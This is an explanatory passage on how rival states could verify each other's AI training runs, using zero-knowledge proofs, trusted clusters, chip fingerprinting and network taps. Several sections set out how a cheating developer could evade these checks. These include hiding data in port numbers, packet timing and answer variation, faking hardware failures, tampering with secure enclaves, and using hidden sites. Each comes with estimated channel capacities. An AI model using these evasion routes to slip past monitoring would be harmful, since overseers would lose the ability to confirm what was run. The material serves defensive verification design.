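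*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) lists three conditions for a zero-knowledge proof. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Practical systems allow a tiny chance of error and usually assume the prover can't break the underlying cryptography.

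Proofs about computation use random questions too. Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Let X have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and Y the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A claims that their product, Z, has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). B picks two random numbers, say r = (1, 2). B multiplies Y by r to get (17, 23), then multiplies X by that result to get (63, 143). Z times r is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If A had written 51 instead of 50, Z times r would have been (63, 145), and the claim would have failed. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this test takes about 1/3,000 of the work of repeating the multiplication.

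Here B sees all three matrices. In a zero-knowledge proof, A first commits to the numbers, and B applies a related test called sumcheck to the commitments. For functions that aren't simple arithmetic, such as exponentials, A proves that every input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

### Why training is hard to prove

The matrix test needs exact arithmetic. On a chip that rounds, the two ways of computing the answer round at different points, so even an honestly computed product can fail. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that earlier systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one A's chips performed. This difference matters for proving which training run took place, though it may not for proving a model's answer to a question.

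A proof also has to cover every intermediate number in the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one light fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. The proof fits on a single chip only because the software handles one layer at a time. A large training run has many thousands of steps. Many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, whereas AI chips are fast because they work with 8 or 16 bits per number.

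The equations in a proof can also reveal the model's design. If B needs them to check the proof, it can learn the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect. Peigné and colleagues attribute this objection to Baker and colleagues, along with an estimate that proving training would add about 500,000 times its cost. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion.

### What the published proofs certify

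In 2023 Garg and others proved the training of logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The same year, *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it described as the first zero-knowledge proof for training deep networks, and applied it to image networks with tens of millions of weights. Abbaszadeh and others followed in 2024 with Kaizen, which, according to Allen and colleagues, was meant to make it easier to combine the proofs of many steps. Language models came later. The main results differ in what they prove as well as in scale:

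| System | What a valid proof shows | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step followed the declared rule | 10 million weights | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One light fine-tuning step followed the declared rule | 13 billion weights | About 4 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A fixed model gets a certain score on chosen text | 13 billion weights | About 2 minutes, added up from tests of its parts |

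Kaizen's figure is for a simplified image network, and Srivastava and colleagues note that the published results cover a single step. At 16 images per step, one pass through the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 would be 3,125 steps, which would take about a month to prove.

VeriLoRA covers a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as performing it, but a run of 1,000 steps would take about three days to prove on one chip. B could then check that each step started from the weights the previous step produced. In tests by Xia and colleagues, checking a proof took 14 to 31 per cent as long as producing it, so B would also need substantial computing power.

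zkLLMPoT is short for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but it doesn't prove training. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, leave out the training steps because proving them would take too long. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts it. Because the weights are already fixed, the trainer can't tune them to the test. The auditor can choose other scores too, such as how the model responds to dangerous requests.

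B could use this to run a membership inference test for attack code without seeing the weights, though the result would still be weak evidence. A would also have to tell B the model's architecture, and the proof concerns a copy of the model with rounded weights.

ZkAudit, which Allen and colleagues describe, is closer to what B wants. The developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any agreed calculation on the committed files, along with a proof that the developer did it correctly. For example, B might ask how many documents contain a certain piece of attack code.

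Proofs of a model's answers have advanced faster than proofs of training. Xia and colleagues cite a company, Attestable, that reports proving 53 tokens a second from a model with 31 billion weights on a single chip. This speed doesn't carry over to training, which also requires computing gradients and updating the weights.

### Proving the end point, or allowing for rounding

For some simple models, the error has a single lowest point, so the finished weights can be checked without checking each training step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prove that the weights lie within a stated distance of the best possible weights for the committed data. The size of the statement being proved doesn't depend on the number of training steps. The method is also meant to stop a prover from choosing a random seed that biases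 the model, since a proof that training was run correctly wouldn't rule this out. If the weights are provably close to the best ones for the committed data, no seed or hidden data can have moved them far from those best weights.

This would suit B very well, but it works only for convex problems, where the error surface is shaped like a bowl, and training a deep network isn't convex.

A second approach is to design proofs that tolerate rounding. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) let both the prover and the verifier calculate approximately. The verifier accepts a result that is very close to the exact answer and, with high probability, rejects one whose error exceeds a chosen limit. Attacks on proof-of-learning showed that cheats can exploit a tolerance, and here a cheat could try to shrink the error a little in every round. Das and colleagues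 therefore set each round's allowance so that a large error in the result will almost certainly still be too large to pass at the end.

The method extends a 2026 protocol by Bitan and others from sums to layered calculations, and it has a zero-knowledge version. It is still theoretical, and would probably suit single training steps better than whole runs because rounding errors build up.

### A design for a full-scale run

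Peigné and colleagues keep the chips' own arithmetic and save work by proving only a random sample of the run. Before training, A publishes a fingerprint of its dataset, its starting weights and a precise description of one training step, including the layer sizes, number formats and update rule. B then picks documents from the dataset by number, and A trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the description. A can't prepare for that step because it doesn't know which documents B will pick.

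At every training step, A's chips compute fingerprints of six sets of intermediate results per layer, and A publishes the fingerprints in a chain. Devices on the network cables separately record what the machines send each other, which makes it harder for A to invent the whole chain. When training ends, B signs the last entry and only then reveals a random seed it committed to at the start. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers A has to prove.

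For each selected step, A loads the stored weights and repeats the step on its own chips, which requires exactly repeatable training. It then feeds the numbers privately into a program that produces the proof. The program checks that the numbers match the published fingerprints. Instead of redoing the whole step, it recalculates 4,605 randomly chosen entries from the result of each matrix multiplication. If 1 per cent of the entries were false, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in 10,000 were false, the chance would be 63 per cent.

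To reproduce the chips' rounding, the program splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and writes the rules for combining them as equations between whole numbers. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. B sees only a fingerprint of the training step's description, and could infer little more than the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

A can also commit to limits before training starts. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, each proof updates a running total and fails once the total exceeds the limit. Peigné and colleagues think enforcing this limit would cost only $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million run, because large violations are easy to spot. If A trained on twice as much data as it declared, for example, half of its steps would use documents missing from the committed dataset, and seven random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing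 this.

For claims about content, the program can run an agreed public classifier on a random sample of the documents. This could show that the share flagged as attack code is below some threshold, but not that it is zero. The classifier could also miss some attack code, and because it is public, A could write code to evade it.

### Which costs are measured

Peigné and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 per cent to a $100 million training budget for a model the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. Only the first figure below comes directly from a measured training run.

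| Item | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6 to 8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight chips |
| Fingerprinting intermediate results | 0.5 to 1.5% | Projected for improved software; the existing version adds 1.6 to 3.3% |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Calculated from the model's size (81 terabytes) |
| Proving the selected steps | About 0.3% | Projected from an assumed proving speed |
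| Building a working prototype | About 36 months | Projected |

The prototype would therefore arrive around mid-2029 if work on the open problems goes well. Peigné and colleagues expect special-purpose verification chips to take six to ten years.

Comparing 2 to 10 per cent with 500,000 times overstates the progress, because the older figure appears to be for proving the entire computation, while the new design leaves most of the run unproved. By Peigné and colleagues' figures, proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, which is 14 times as much as the training but still far less than the $50 trillion implied by the older figure.

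Proving only a sample of the steps also leaves the same gap as in *Training Witnesses*. If B selected 1,000 of the 100,000 steps, a single false step would go undetected 99 times out of 100. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

### What the design doesn't cover yet

Peigné and colleagues list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, in the chips' own arithmetic. Nobody has done this even for a network with a million weights. If it were infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

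The design covers the pre-training of models that use all their weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks and picks them as it runs, so A can't describe the whole calculation in advance. A would have to commit to those choices at every step and prove that the model made them correctly. To cover reinforcement learning, A would also need to fix the random seeds for the model's attempts and prove how it scored them. Peigné and colleagues suggest starting with maths and coding tasks that a program can mark. The design also leaves out training across several sites, because different parties may control the links between them. Frontier developers increasingly rely on all three methods, so the current design would cover few frontier models from start to finish.

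The estimate of 2 to 10 per cent also leaves out a common way of splitting each layer among the chips in a server. With current software, making those chips add their results in a fixed order reduces the bandwidth between them by at least 64 per cent. Peigné and colleagues think custom software could avoid most of this loss.

Even chips that nobody has tampered with occasionally make errors that go unnoticed. A run of this size might have 100 to 1,000 of them. Such an error could make A fail a check even if A is honest, but A could also use chip errors as an excuse for a false result. Nobody has a reliable test to distinguish these cases.

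### A sealed computer that both sides trust

The simpler alternative is a joint data centre that re-runs the training or tests the model and reports only the agreed answers. Baker and colleagues describe one version, a "trusted cluster". B supplies, secures and operates the chips, so that A can't make them approve a false record. A controls the room around the chips. A blocks cables and radio signals, supervises the operators and their screens, and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device.

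Limiting the output limits how much a dishonest operator can leak. A thousand yes-or-no answers can carry at most 1,000 bits, while the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, take up about 6.5 trillion bits. B couldn't smuggle the model out this way, though it might learn a valuable setting. A can reduce that risk further by working out the expected answers in advance and checking the actual ones against them before they are released.

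A sealed cluster can run ordinary training software and needs no new proof for each type of model. Verifiers can use it to replay every step and investigate anything odd, whereas a cryptographic proof establishes only the specific claim it was written to prove. Baker and colleagues suggest that human inspectors could work inside the cluster in isolation, or that AI agents could investigate and then have their memories wiped. Both states would have to trust those agents.

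The chips are the weak point. To reproduce A's results exactly, B may need the same model of chip that A used. If A's suppliers made that chip, it could contain a hidden circuit that lets false records pass B's check. B could ask A to convert its code for chips that B trusts, but the results might then match only approximately. Simulating A's chips would avoid the problem, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing and is practical only on a very small scale.

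A, for its part, worries that its files will leak. A hidden transmitter or a bribed guard could be enough, and A could never take the files back. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that preventing such leaks might require new AI hardware or very strict security. With a zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, the files stay on A's own machines.

Even so, the sealed computer looks like the better prospect for checking a whole run in the next few years. It requires difficult engineering and a lot of diplomacy, but it doesn't depend on anyone finding a practical way to prove the backward calculation. Cryptographic proofs could take on smaller jobs sooner. A could use them in its own data centre to prove its model's score on a test that B chooses, or to prove a short stretch of fine-tuning. It would then bring the full record to the sealed computer only for the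 replay.

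## Records taken from chips and network cables

A replay in a sealed computer tests only the records that A brings to it. If A trained a second model and left it out of those records, nobody will replay that run. A could also present a consistent log of a run that its chips never performed, to account for weeks they spent on something else. Shavit acknowledges that publishing fingerprints of training transcripts wouldn't prove that a company had trained no other models. To catch either lie, B needs evidence from a source other than A's software. Researchers have proposed taking it from the chips that do the training, or from the cables that connect them to the outside world.

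### Fingerprints of the weights in a chip's memory

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into pieces, called shards, and each chip holds and updates one. In Shavit's 2023 scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip at random moments and copies the shard to A's own storage. It also hashes the shard and keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. The moments must be random so that A can't predict them and swap in innocent weights just before each copy.

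Inspectors later pick chips at random from a register of all the chips A owns. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints. If A doesn't want inspectors in its data centre, it can send the servers to a neutral site. For every fingerprint, A must supply the shard and the transcript of a run that would have produced that shard. A cluster that both sides trust then re-runs the relevant segment. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so an unrelated run is extremely unlikely to produce the same one.

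B needs to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. The number of chips it must inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × Tₘ / T

where p is the chance of detection that B wants, H the limit on training in FLOP, a the FLOP that one chip can perform in a day, T the length of the run in days, C the number of chips A owns, f the average number of fingerprints a chip stores per day, and Tₘ the monitoring period in days.

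Suppose A owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and H is 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about what Google used to train its PaLM language model. One chip running at full speed would need 29,600 days to do that much computation, so a 30-day run needs about 990 chips, or 1 per cent of A's stock. If each chip stores a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those chips will have at least one after 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.94 per cent chance of holding evidence, and B must inspect 245 chips a month for a 90 per cent chance of finding some. For a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP, inspecting five chips a month would give the same chance.

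The calculation counts only training beyond H, since weights from before that point could belong to a legal run. A run must therefore reach 2H before the guarantee applies, though B can compensate by setting H at half the agreed limit. By Shavit's calculation, using fewer chips for longer lowers A's chance of detection by less than 5 per cent, because B gets more rounds of inspection. Monitoring the whole world for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP might take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

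Small runs are much harder to catch. If A fine-tuned a model on attack code with 100 of its chips for a single day, only about ten of those chips would store a fingerprint. With 245 inspections that month, B would have a 2 per cent chance of finding any of the ten.

A can also lie about the fingerprints that B does find. It might report one long run as many short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, much as proof-of-learning does. A fine-tuned model would again need the older model's history.

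The scheme works only if the chip runs firmware that keeps the log. The chipmaker would have to approve only such firmware, and the chip would have to refuse any other. Shavit accepts that somebody with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat these protections, and relies on inspectors noticing the damage afterwards. If the chipmaker is one of A's own companies, it might build in a way to switch the logging off, which would leave no damage for inspectors to find.

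Another gap is that the same chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and nobody has a simple way to tell such work from training. Until somebody finds one, A would have to be allowed some chips without the logging firmware, and the scheme could verify only the work done on the rest.

### Signed statements from secure chips

Some processors have a secure mode, or trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement of what code is running. The manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It then computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the loaded code and signs it with a key that depends on the secret key. B compares the fingerprint with that of the program A promised to run, and uses the manufacturer's public records to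 check that the signature came from a real chip.

With the right program, such a statement could show that A ran a particular safety test, or that a training run stayed below a compute limit, without revealing the weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the H100's secure mode doesn't cover jobs spread over several chips, although Nvidia has indicated that a later generation will. Any such statement would also describe only the chips that signed it.

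These modes are a poor fit for rivals. Cloud companies mainly use them to reassure customers and have little reason to attack their own machines in a laboratory, whereas A has a strong reason to do so. Since 2025, several research teams have published attacks that use an inexpensive device fitted between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secrets from the secure modes of current processors, in some cases including the keys that sign the statements. Anyone with such a key can sign a false statement about what code ran. Chipmakers generally say that their secure modes aren't meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

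A can practise tampering on spare chips indefinitely, and it needs to succeed only once before it starts cheating. So B should treat a signed statement from a chip in A's possession as A's own claim, unless guards or inspectors can show that nobody opened the machine. Ansari argues that because no hardware is completely tamper-proof, verification should aim for hardware on which tampering leaves visible traces, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals. Visible traces help against someone who has to force a chip open, but much less against someone who can attach a device to read the chip's memory lines and then remove it.

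### A second processor to watch the first

Ansari describes a more ambitious design by Petrie and colleagues, called FlexHEG, which builds the monitor into new hardware. Every AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", and all instructions and data going to or from the chip pass through this processor. It can count the chip's operations, record fingerprints of the training data and block work that breaks an agreed rule. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

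Such a processor could record far more than occasional fingerprints of weights, for short runs as well as long ones. It could also support a claim that A did not do something, by accounting for everything the chip did. But if A defeats this one processor, all the records from that chip become worthless. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the processor would slow the AI chip down.

It would also arrive late. Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, expect leading chip companies to need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If work started now, they would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Adapting the H100's existing counters of operations and data transfers would be quicker, but engineers designed those counters for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware.

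Two rivals would also have to agree on who makes the guarantee processor. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers this close to hopeless. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon during manufacture. Because they added no circuits and kept the same layout, even an electron microscope would hardly reveal the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

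### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

A network tap avoids the problem by recording what passes through the cables instead of what happens inside the chips. A training cluster is of little use unless data can get in and weights can get out. If B holds fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves the cluster, A has to explain how all that traffic fits the work it declared.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a device that would sit on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The device computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each group of packets and sends B only the fingerprints, while A stores the traffic. Later, B picks fingerprints at random and A hands the matching traffic to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation and checks that it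 produces exactly the same packets. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is.

B supplies the processor that computes the fingerprints, so A can't make it leave anything out. A worries that B's processor will leak secrets along with the fingerprints. The fibre carrying its output therefore runs through an optical splitter, which copies the light into a second fibre. A uses the copy to recompute each fingerprint and look for anything extra. B's processor could still hide a message in the timing of the light pulses, so a device belonging to A receives the output and sends it on at fixed times. A second splitter lets B's processor check that A's device hasn't altered the fingerprints. The splitters and similar optical components are the only parts that both states have to trust. The simplest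 splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

Each fingerprint also has to cover enough text that B can't find the contents by hashing every likely candidate. The paper estimates that a chip built for Bitcoin mining could identify most meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month, and suggests that each fingerprint cover at least ten tokens.

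By a deliberately pessimistic estimate, A would need to store 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 chips that answer users' questions at full speed. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

### What could still get past the tap

If A did train a second model in the cluster, it could try to hide the results in ordinary traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates how much information several methods could carry, and proposes a remedy for each:

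| Where A hides the data | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The port number, which the computer opening a connection can choose freely | About 15 bits per connection | Overwrite it with a random number that both states help to generate |
| The number of packets sent in each hundredth of a second | Up to 19 bits each time, on a fast link | Send a fixed number |
| Small variations in a model's answers | About 40 million bits a second from 200,000 chips | Require exact replay |
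| Faked hardware failures that cut answers short | About 1,000 bits a day | Look for unusual failure rates |

Variation in a model's answers is by far the biggest problem. Without exact replay, inspectors have to tolerate small differences between A's answers and their own, which gives A room to hide about 0.1 bits of data per token. If the cluster were fully busy and A controlled every answer, A could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would remove that room, so the reproducible arithmetic described earlier matters for taps as well.

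A tap also can't detect a hidden computation whose answer is very short. For example, A might use the cluster to find out which of two secret training methods works better, and would then need to get out only one bit.

All these capacities are estimates, because nobody has yet built the device. The team's Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. The team argues that the device is feasible because other people have built the separate parts and run them at full speed. The German stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of taps to record and time the traffic on its trading network.

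### A full system for two hostile states

Cankaya's working draft, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines such taps with guards, inspections and an auditing room. It assumes that A's government and all its companies may cheat together, and that B's government and companies may use the inspections to steal A's weights and data.

A's chips sit in units connected to the outside only through the taps. A keeps the recorded traffic and writes a manifest listing which fingerprints belong to which file or answer. To check something, B sends its chosen fingerprints over a one-way optical link into an auditing room inside A's data centre, so A's files never have to leave the building. The room contains at least three small clusters made from different components, including one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster checks A's files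 against the fingerprints, repeats the computation and looks for violations. Nothing leaves the room unless the clusters' results agree, and if they find no problem, the output can be just the list of fingerprints they checked.

If A can't produce a file that matches a fingerprint, it fails the check outright. If a repeated computation gives a different result, or the clusters produce different results from each other, the two states have to investigate.

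As with the sealed computer described earlier, B may have to rely on fast chips from A's suppliers. The draft's solution is to split the job between two machines. A simple computer that B trusts holds the result A claimed and sends only the inputs to the fast chip. When the fast chip returns its own result, the simple computer compares the two. A sabotaged chip can't simply return the claimed result, because it never receives it. This seems a good but incomplete defence, since A supplies the inputs and could try to hide the claimed result in them.

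Training is harder to monitor than the use of finished models. The chips in a training run constantly exchange updates, so B must either tap a boundary that encloses the entire cluster or tap the cables inside it. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the boundary would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre. Internal cables carry far more data, and taps on them would probably have to be introduced in stages and might record only random samples of the traffic.

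The system could also test whether a hidden model is stored in the chips' memory. B sends enough random data to fill the memory, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it and times the answers. A server can read its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond, but fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. If the answers come back fast enough, the memory is full of B's data and has no room for anything else. Filling the fast memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks hours. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can reliably tell one server's memory from another's.

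Finally, A might bypass the cables and send data out by radio or through the power supply. Cankaya recommends filtering the power lines and jamming radio signals. The aim is to keep hidden channels below about a thousand bits a second, because blocking them completely is probably impossible. At that rate, A would need more than 250 years to send out the terabyte model.

Engineers have started to build parts of this system. By the summer of 2026, Amodo, a British hardware firm, was working on a pilot that combined network taps with re-computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, was running a testbed of H100 servers for verification methods. A government-funded team there was trying to defeat the methods and publishing its results even when a method failed. Both projects are tiny compared with a frontier cluster. A state could also build a private copy of the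 finished system and test attacks on it until one worked reliably.

### Exact replay and false alarms

Readers of the draft's online version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, questioned whether exact replay was realistic. One argued that every piece of software in the data centre would have to give repeatable results, and that any update could break this unnoticed. The requirement would also burden honest developers, who might move their work to chips outside the system. Cankaya replied that common software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and the reader accepted this.

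The reader didn't accept it for training, and Cankaya agreed that training was a different problem. He suggested verifying the use of finished models first, and relying on tests of new models until methods for training are ready. The outlook is somewhat better than it seems from this exchange, because Rhyner and colleagues demonstrated exact training on models with up to 14 billion weights. But the system is least developed for verifying training, which is what B most needs to find out how A's model was made.

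Another reader asked whether the system would rule out training across several data centres, since the links between them carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to guard. Cankaya answered that B could sample those links at random, and that future clusters will probably be large enough to make such training unnecessary. The second point may be optimistic, because frontier developers have been moving towards training across several sites.

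The objection about false alarms has the weakest reply. Cankaya's draft relies on the argument that being caught even once would be unacceptable to A. This holds only if B can tell cheating from other causes of a mismatch, such as a faulty chip or a mistake in the checking software. The draft also proposes AI systems that read the recorded data and judge whether it breaks the rules, and a reader named Fowler expected these to flag a lot of honest work. Suppose such a system wrongly flags one honest record in a thousand, and one record in 100,000 really is a violation. Out of a million records, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and detect at most ten violations. A's violations could go unnoticed among the false alarms, especially once B got used to ignoring them.

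Cankaya recognises in the draft that the agreement will collapse if B treats every fault as a violation, but that A has little to fear if it can blame every violation on a fault. Cankaya therefore wants the states to run tests to learn which false alarms are common. They would also agree in advance on a series of steps, each requiring A to disclose more, until they can tell an accident from a deception. The draft doesn't specify these steps. A critic in the online discussion pointed out that no procedure can make up for a detector that is wrong too often.

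The problem is worst for judgements about content, such as whether a document counts as attack code. Exact replay should raise far fewer alarms, because it only checks whether the numbers match. The unnoticed chip errors described earlier would still cause some.

### Sites that the verifier doesn't know about

B can only get tap records from buildings where it has installed taps. A reader of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that the two states would at least need a shared system for tracking chips, since A's government and companies could otherwise build secret data centres together. Cankaya agreed, but left the problem out of the draft and said the solutions were more political than technical.

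Secret sites also weaken the checks at the known ones, because monitored chips might do part of a hidden site's work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines this problem under a stricter agreement that bans training and allows A only to run finished models. It assumes that A has hidden 5 per cent of its computing power, and notes that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden weapons such as tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15 per cent. It concludes that the taps and re-computation that existed as prototypes would hardly slow training under these conditions.

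It then gives three thresholds, any one of which would probably make training impractical with current methods. B could prove that declared work takes up more than 95 per cent of the monitored chips' computation or memory, or have the memory wiped every few minutes. B could also re-compute A's outputs so precisely that less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic could carry hidden data, compared with about 1 per cent for the prototypes. In a later note, the author judged that engineers could develop these measures at short notice, and expected prototypes of some within months.

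The 95 per cent threshold follows from the assumption about hidden chips. If 5 per cent of A's computing power is already hidden, secretly using a few per cent of the monitored chips adds little to it. If only 1 per cent is hidden, the same few per cent would multiply A's secret computing power. B therefore needs a rough idea of how many chips A has elsewhere before it can decide how strict the taps need to be.

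## Accounting for all of a rival's computing power

Even if B re-runs every step in A's training record and every step matches, B has learned about only one model. To rule out a second model, B has to find out how A used the computing time on all of its chips.

B can do this by drawing up an account. It lists A's chips, estimates how much work they could have done over a period, subtracts the work that A has declared, and asks A to explain what remains:

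unexplained work = (chips × rated speed × utilisation × time) − declared work

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100 per cent, partly because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. If the unexplained work is small, A can't have done much undeclared training on the listed chips.

### Six operations per weight per token

For most language models, two numbers are enough to estimate the compute used in training. When the model reads a token, it does about one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Calculating the gradient takes about twice as much work again, which makes six operations in all:

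training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The run therefore needed about

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the same total and notes that Meta used 16,384 H100 chips. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of that rate, the cluster performed 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and needed 5.8 million seconds, or about 68 days, to reach that total.

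The result depends heavily on the assumed 40 per cent. The same run would take 90 days at 30 per cent and 54 days at 50 per cent. If A's chips really ran at 40 per cent but A persuaded B that 30 per cent was normal, B would miss a quarter of their work. B could guard against this by timing A's chips as they re-run a declared segment, though A might slow them down for the test.

The number format matters even more. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts the H100's speed at 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, twice the 16-bit figure. If B assumed 16-bit training and A used 8 bits, B would underestimate the chips' capacity by half. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed to convert different chips into "H100-equivalents", so that a mix of chips can be added into one total.

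Some of the unexplained computing power will have been idle for innocent reasons. Data centres keep spare chips, new racks may stand unused for a while, and chips break. According to Rahman, Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days of training Llama 3.1, or one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have 48 failures a day, and A could report false failures to hide real work.

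### What an unexplained 6 per cent could train

A fleet of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation can perform about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. The Llama run would take up only 3 per cent of that. If A couldn't account for 6 per cent of the fleet's work, the missing amount would be

0.06 × 1.25 × 10²⁷ ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is enough to train Llama 3.1 twice, and more than the 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI, as cited by Rahman, estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5. It would stay under the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP that A and B accepted, but only if A trained in 16-bit format. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, the missing work could reach 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

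Large developers have many more chips than this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the lower figure is right, six per cent of the company's computing power could provide 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The wide range also shows how little an outsider can learn without the company's records.

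A fixed percentage becomes less reassuring as computing capacity grows and training methods improve. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new global AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. Rahman cites an estimate that pre-training efficiency triples each year, so the same hidden compute would produce a better model the following year. B would have to keep reducing the permitted error to maintain the same protection.

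### The compute disclosures proposed in November 2026

The 6 per cent comes from a proposal to audit AI companies. On November 10, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, called for companies to report regularly how they divide their computing among research, safety work and customers. Independent auditors would need to confirm that the computing they can see went where the company says and that the company isn't using any they can't see.

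A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how this might work. A company would log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. It would add other details depending on the job:

| Type of work | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets; the jobs and AI agents it started; the agent that started it |
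| Serving customers | Customer's access key, model and number of tokens; whether the results feed into training; the conversation, if the company is allowed to keep it |
| Internal use of models | Access key, model, number of tokens and usually the transcript; any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring other work | Owner, model, number of tokens and usually the transcript; the work it monitors |

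An auditor could use the links between jobs to trace a training run back to the AI agent that launched it. The company would then convert its chip-hours to a common unit, and AI systems and staff would sort the jobs by purpose. Dean and Larsen count a job as "capabilities" work if it helps at all to make models more capable, even if it also improves safety. Such work includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, and running models to support either. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely and has many borderline cases.

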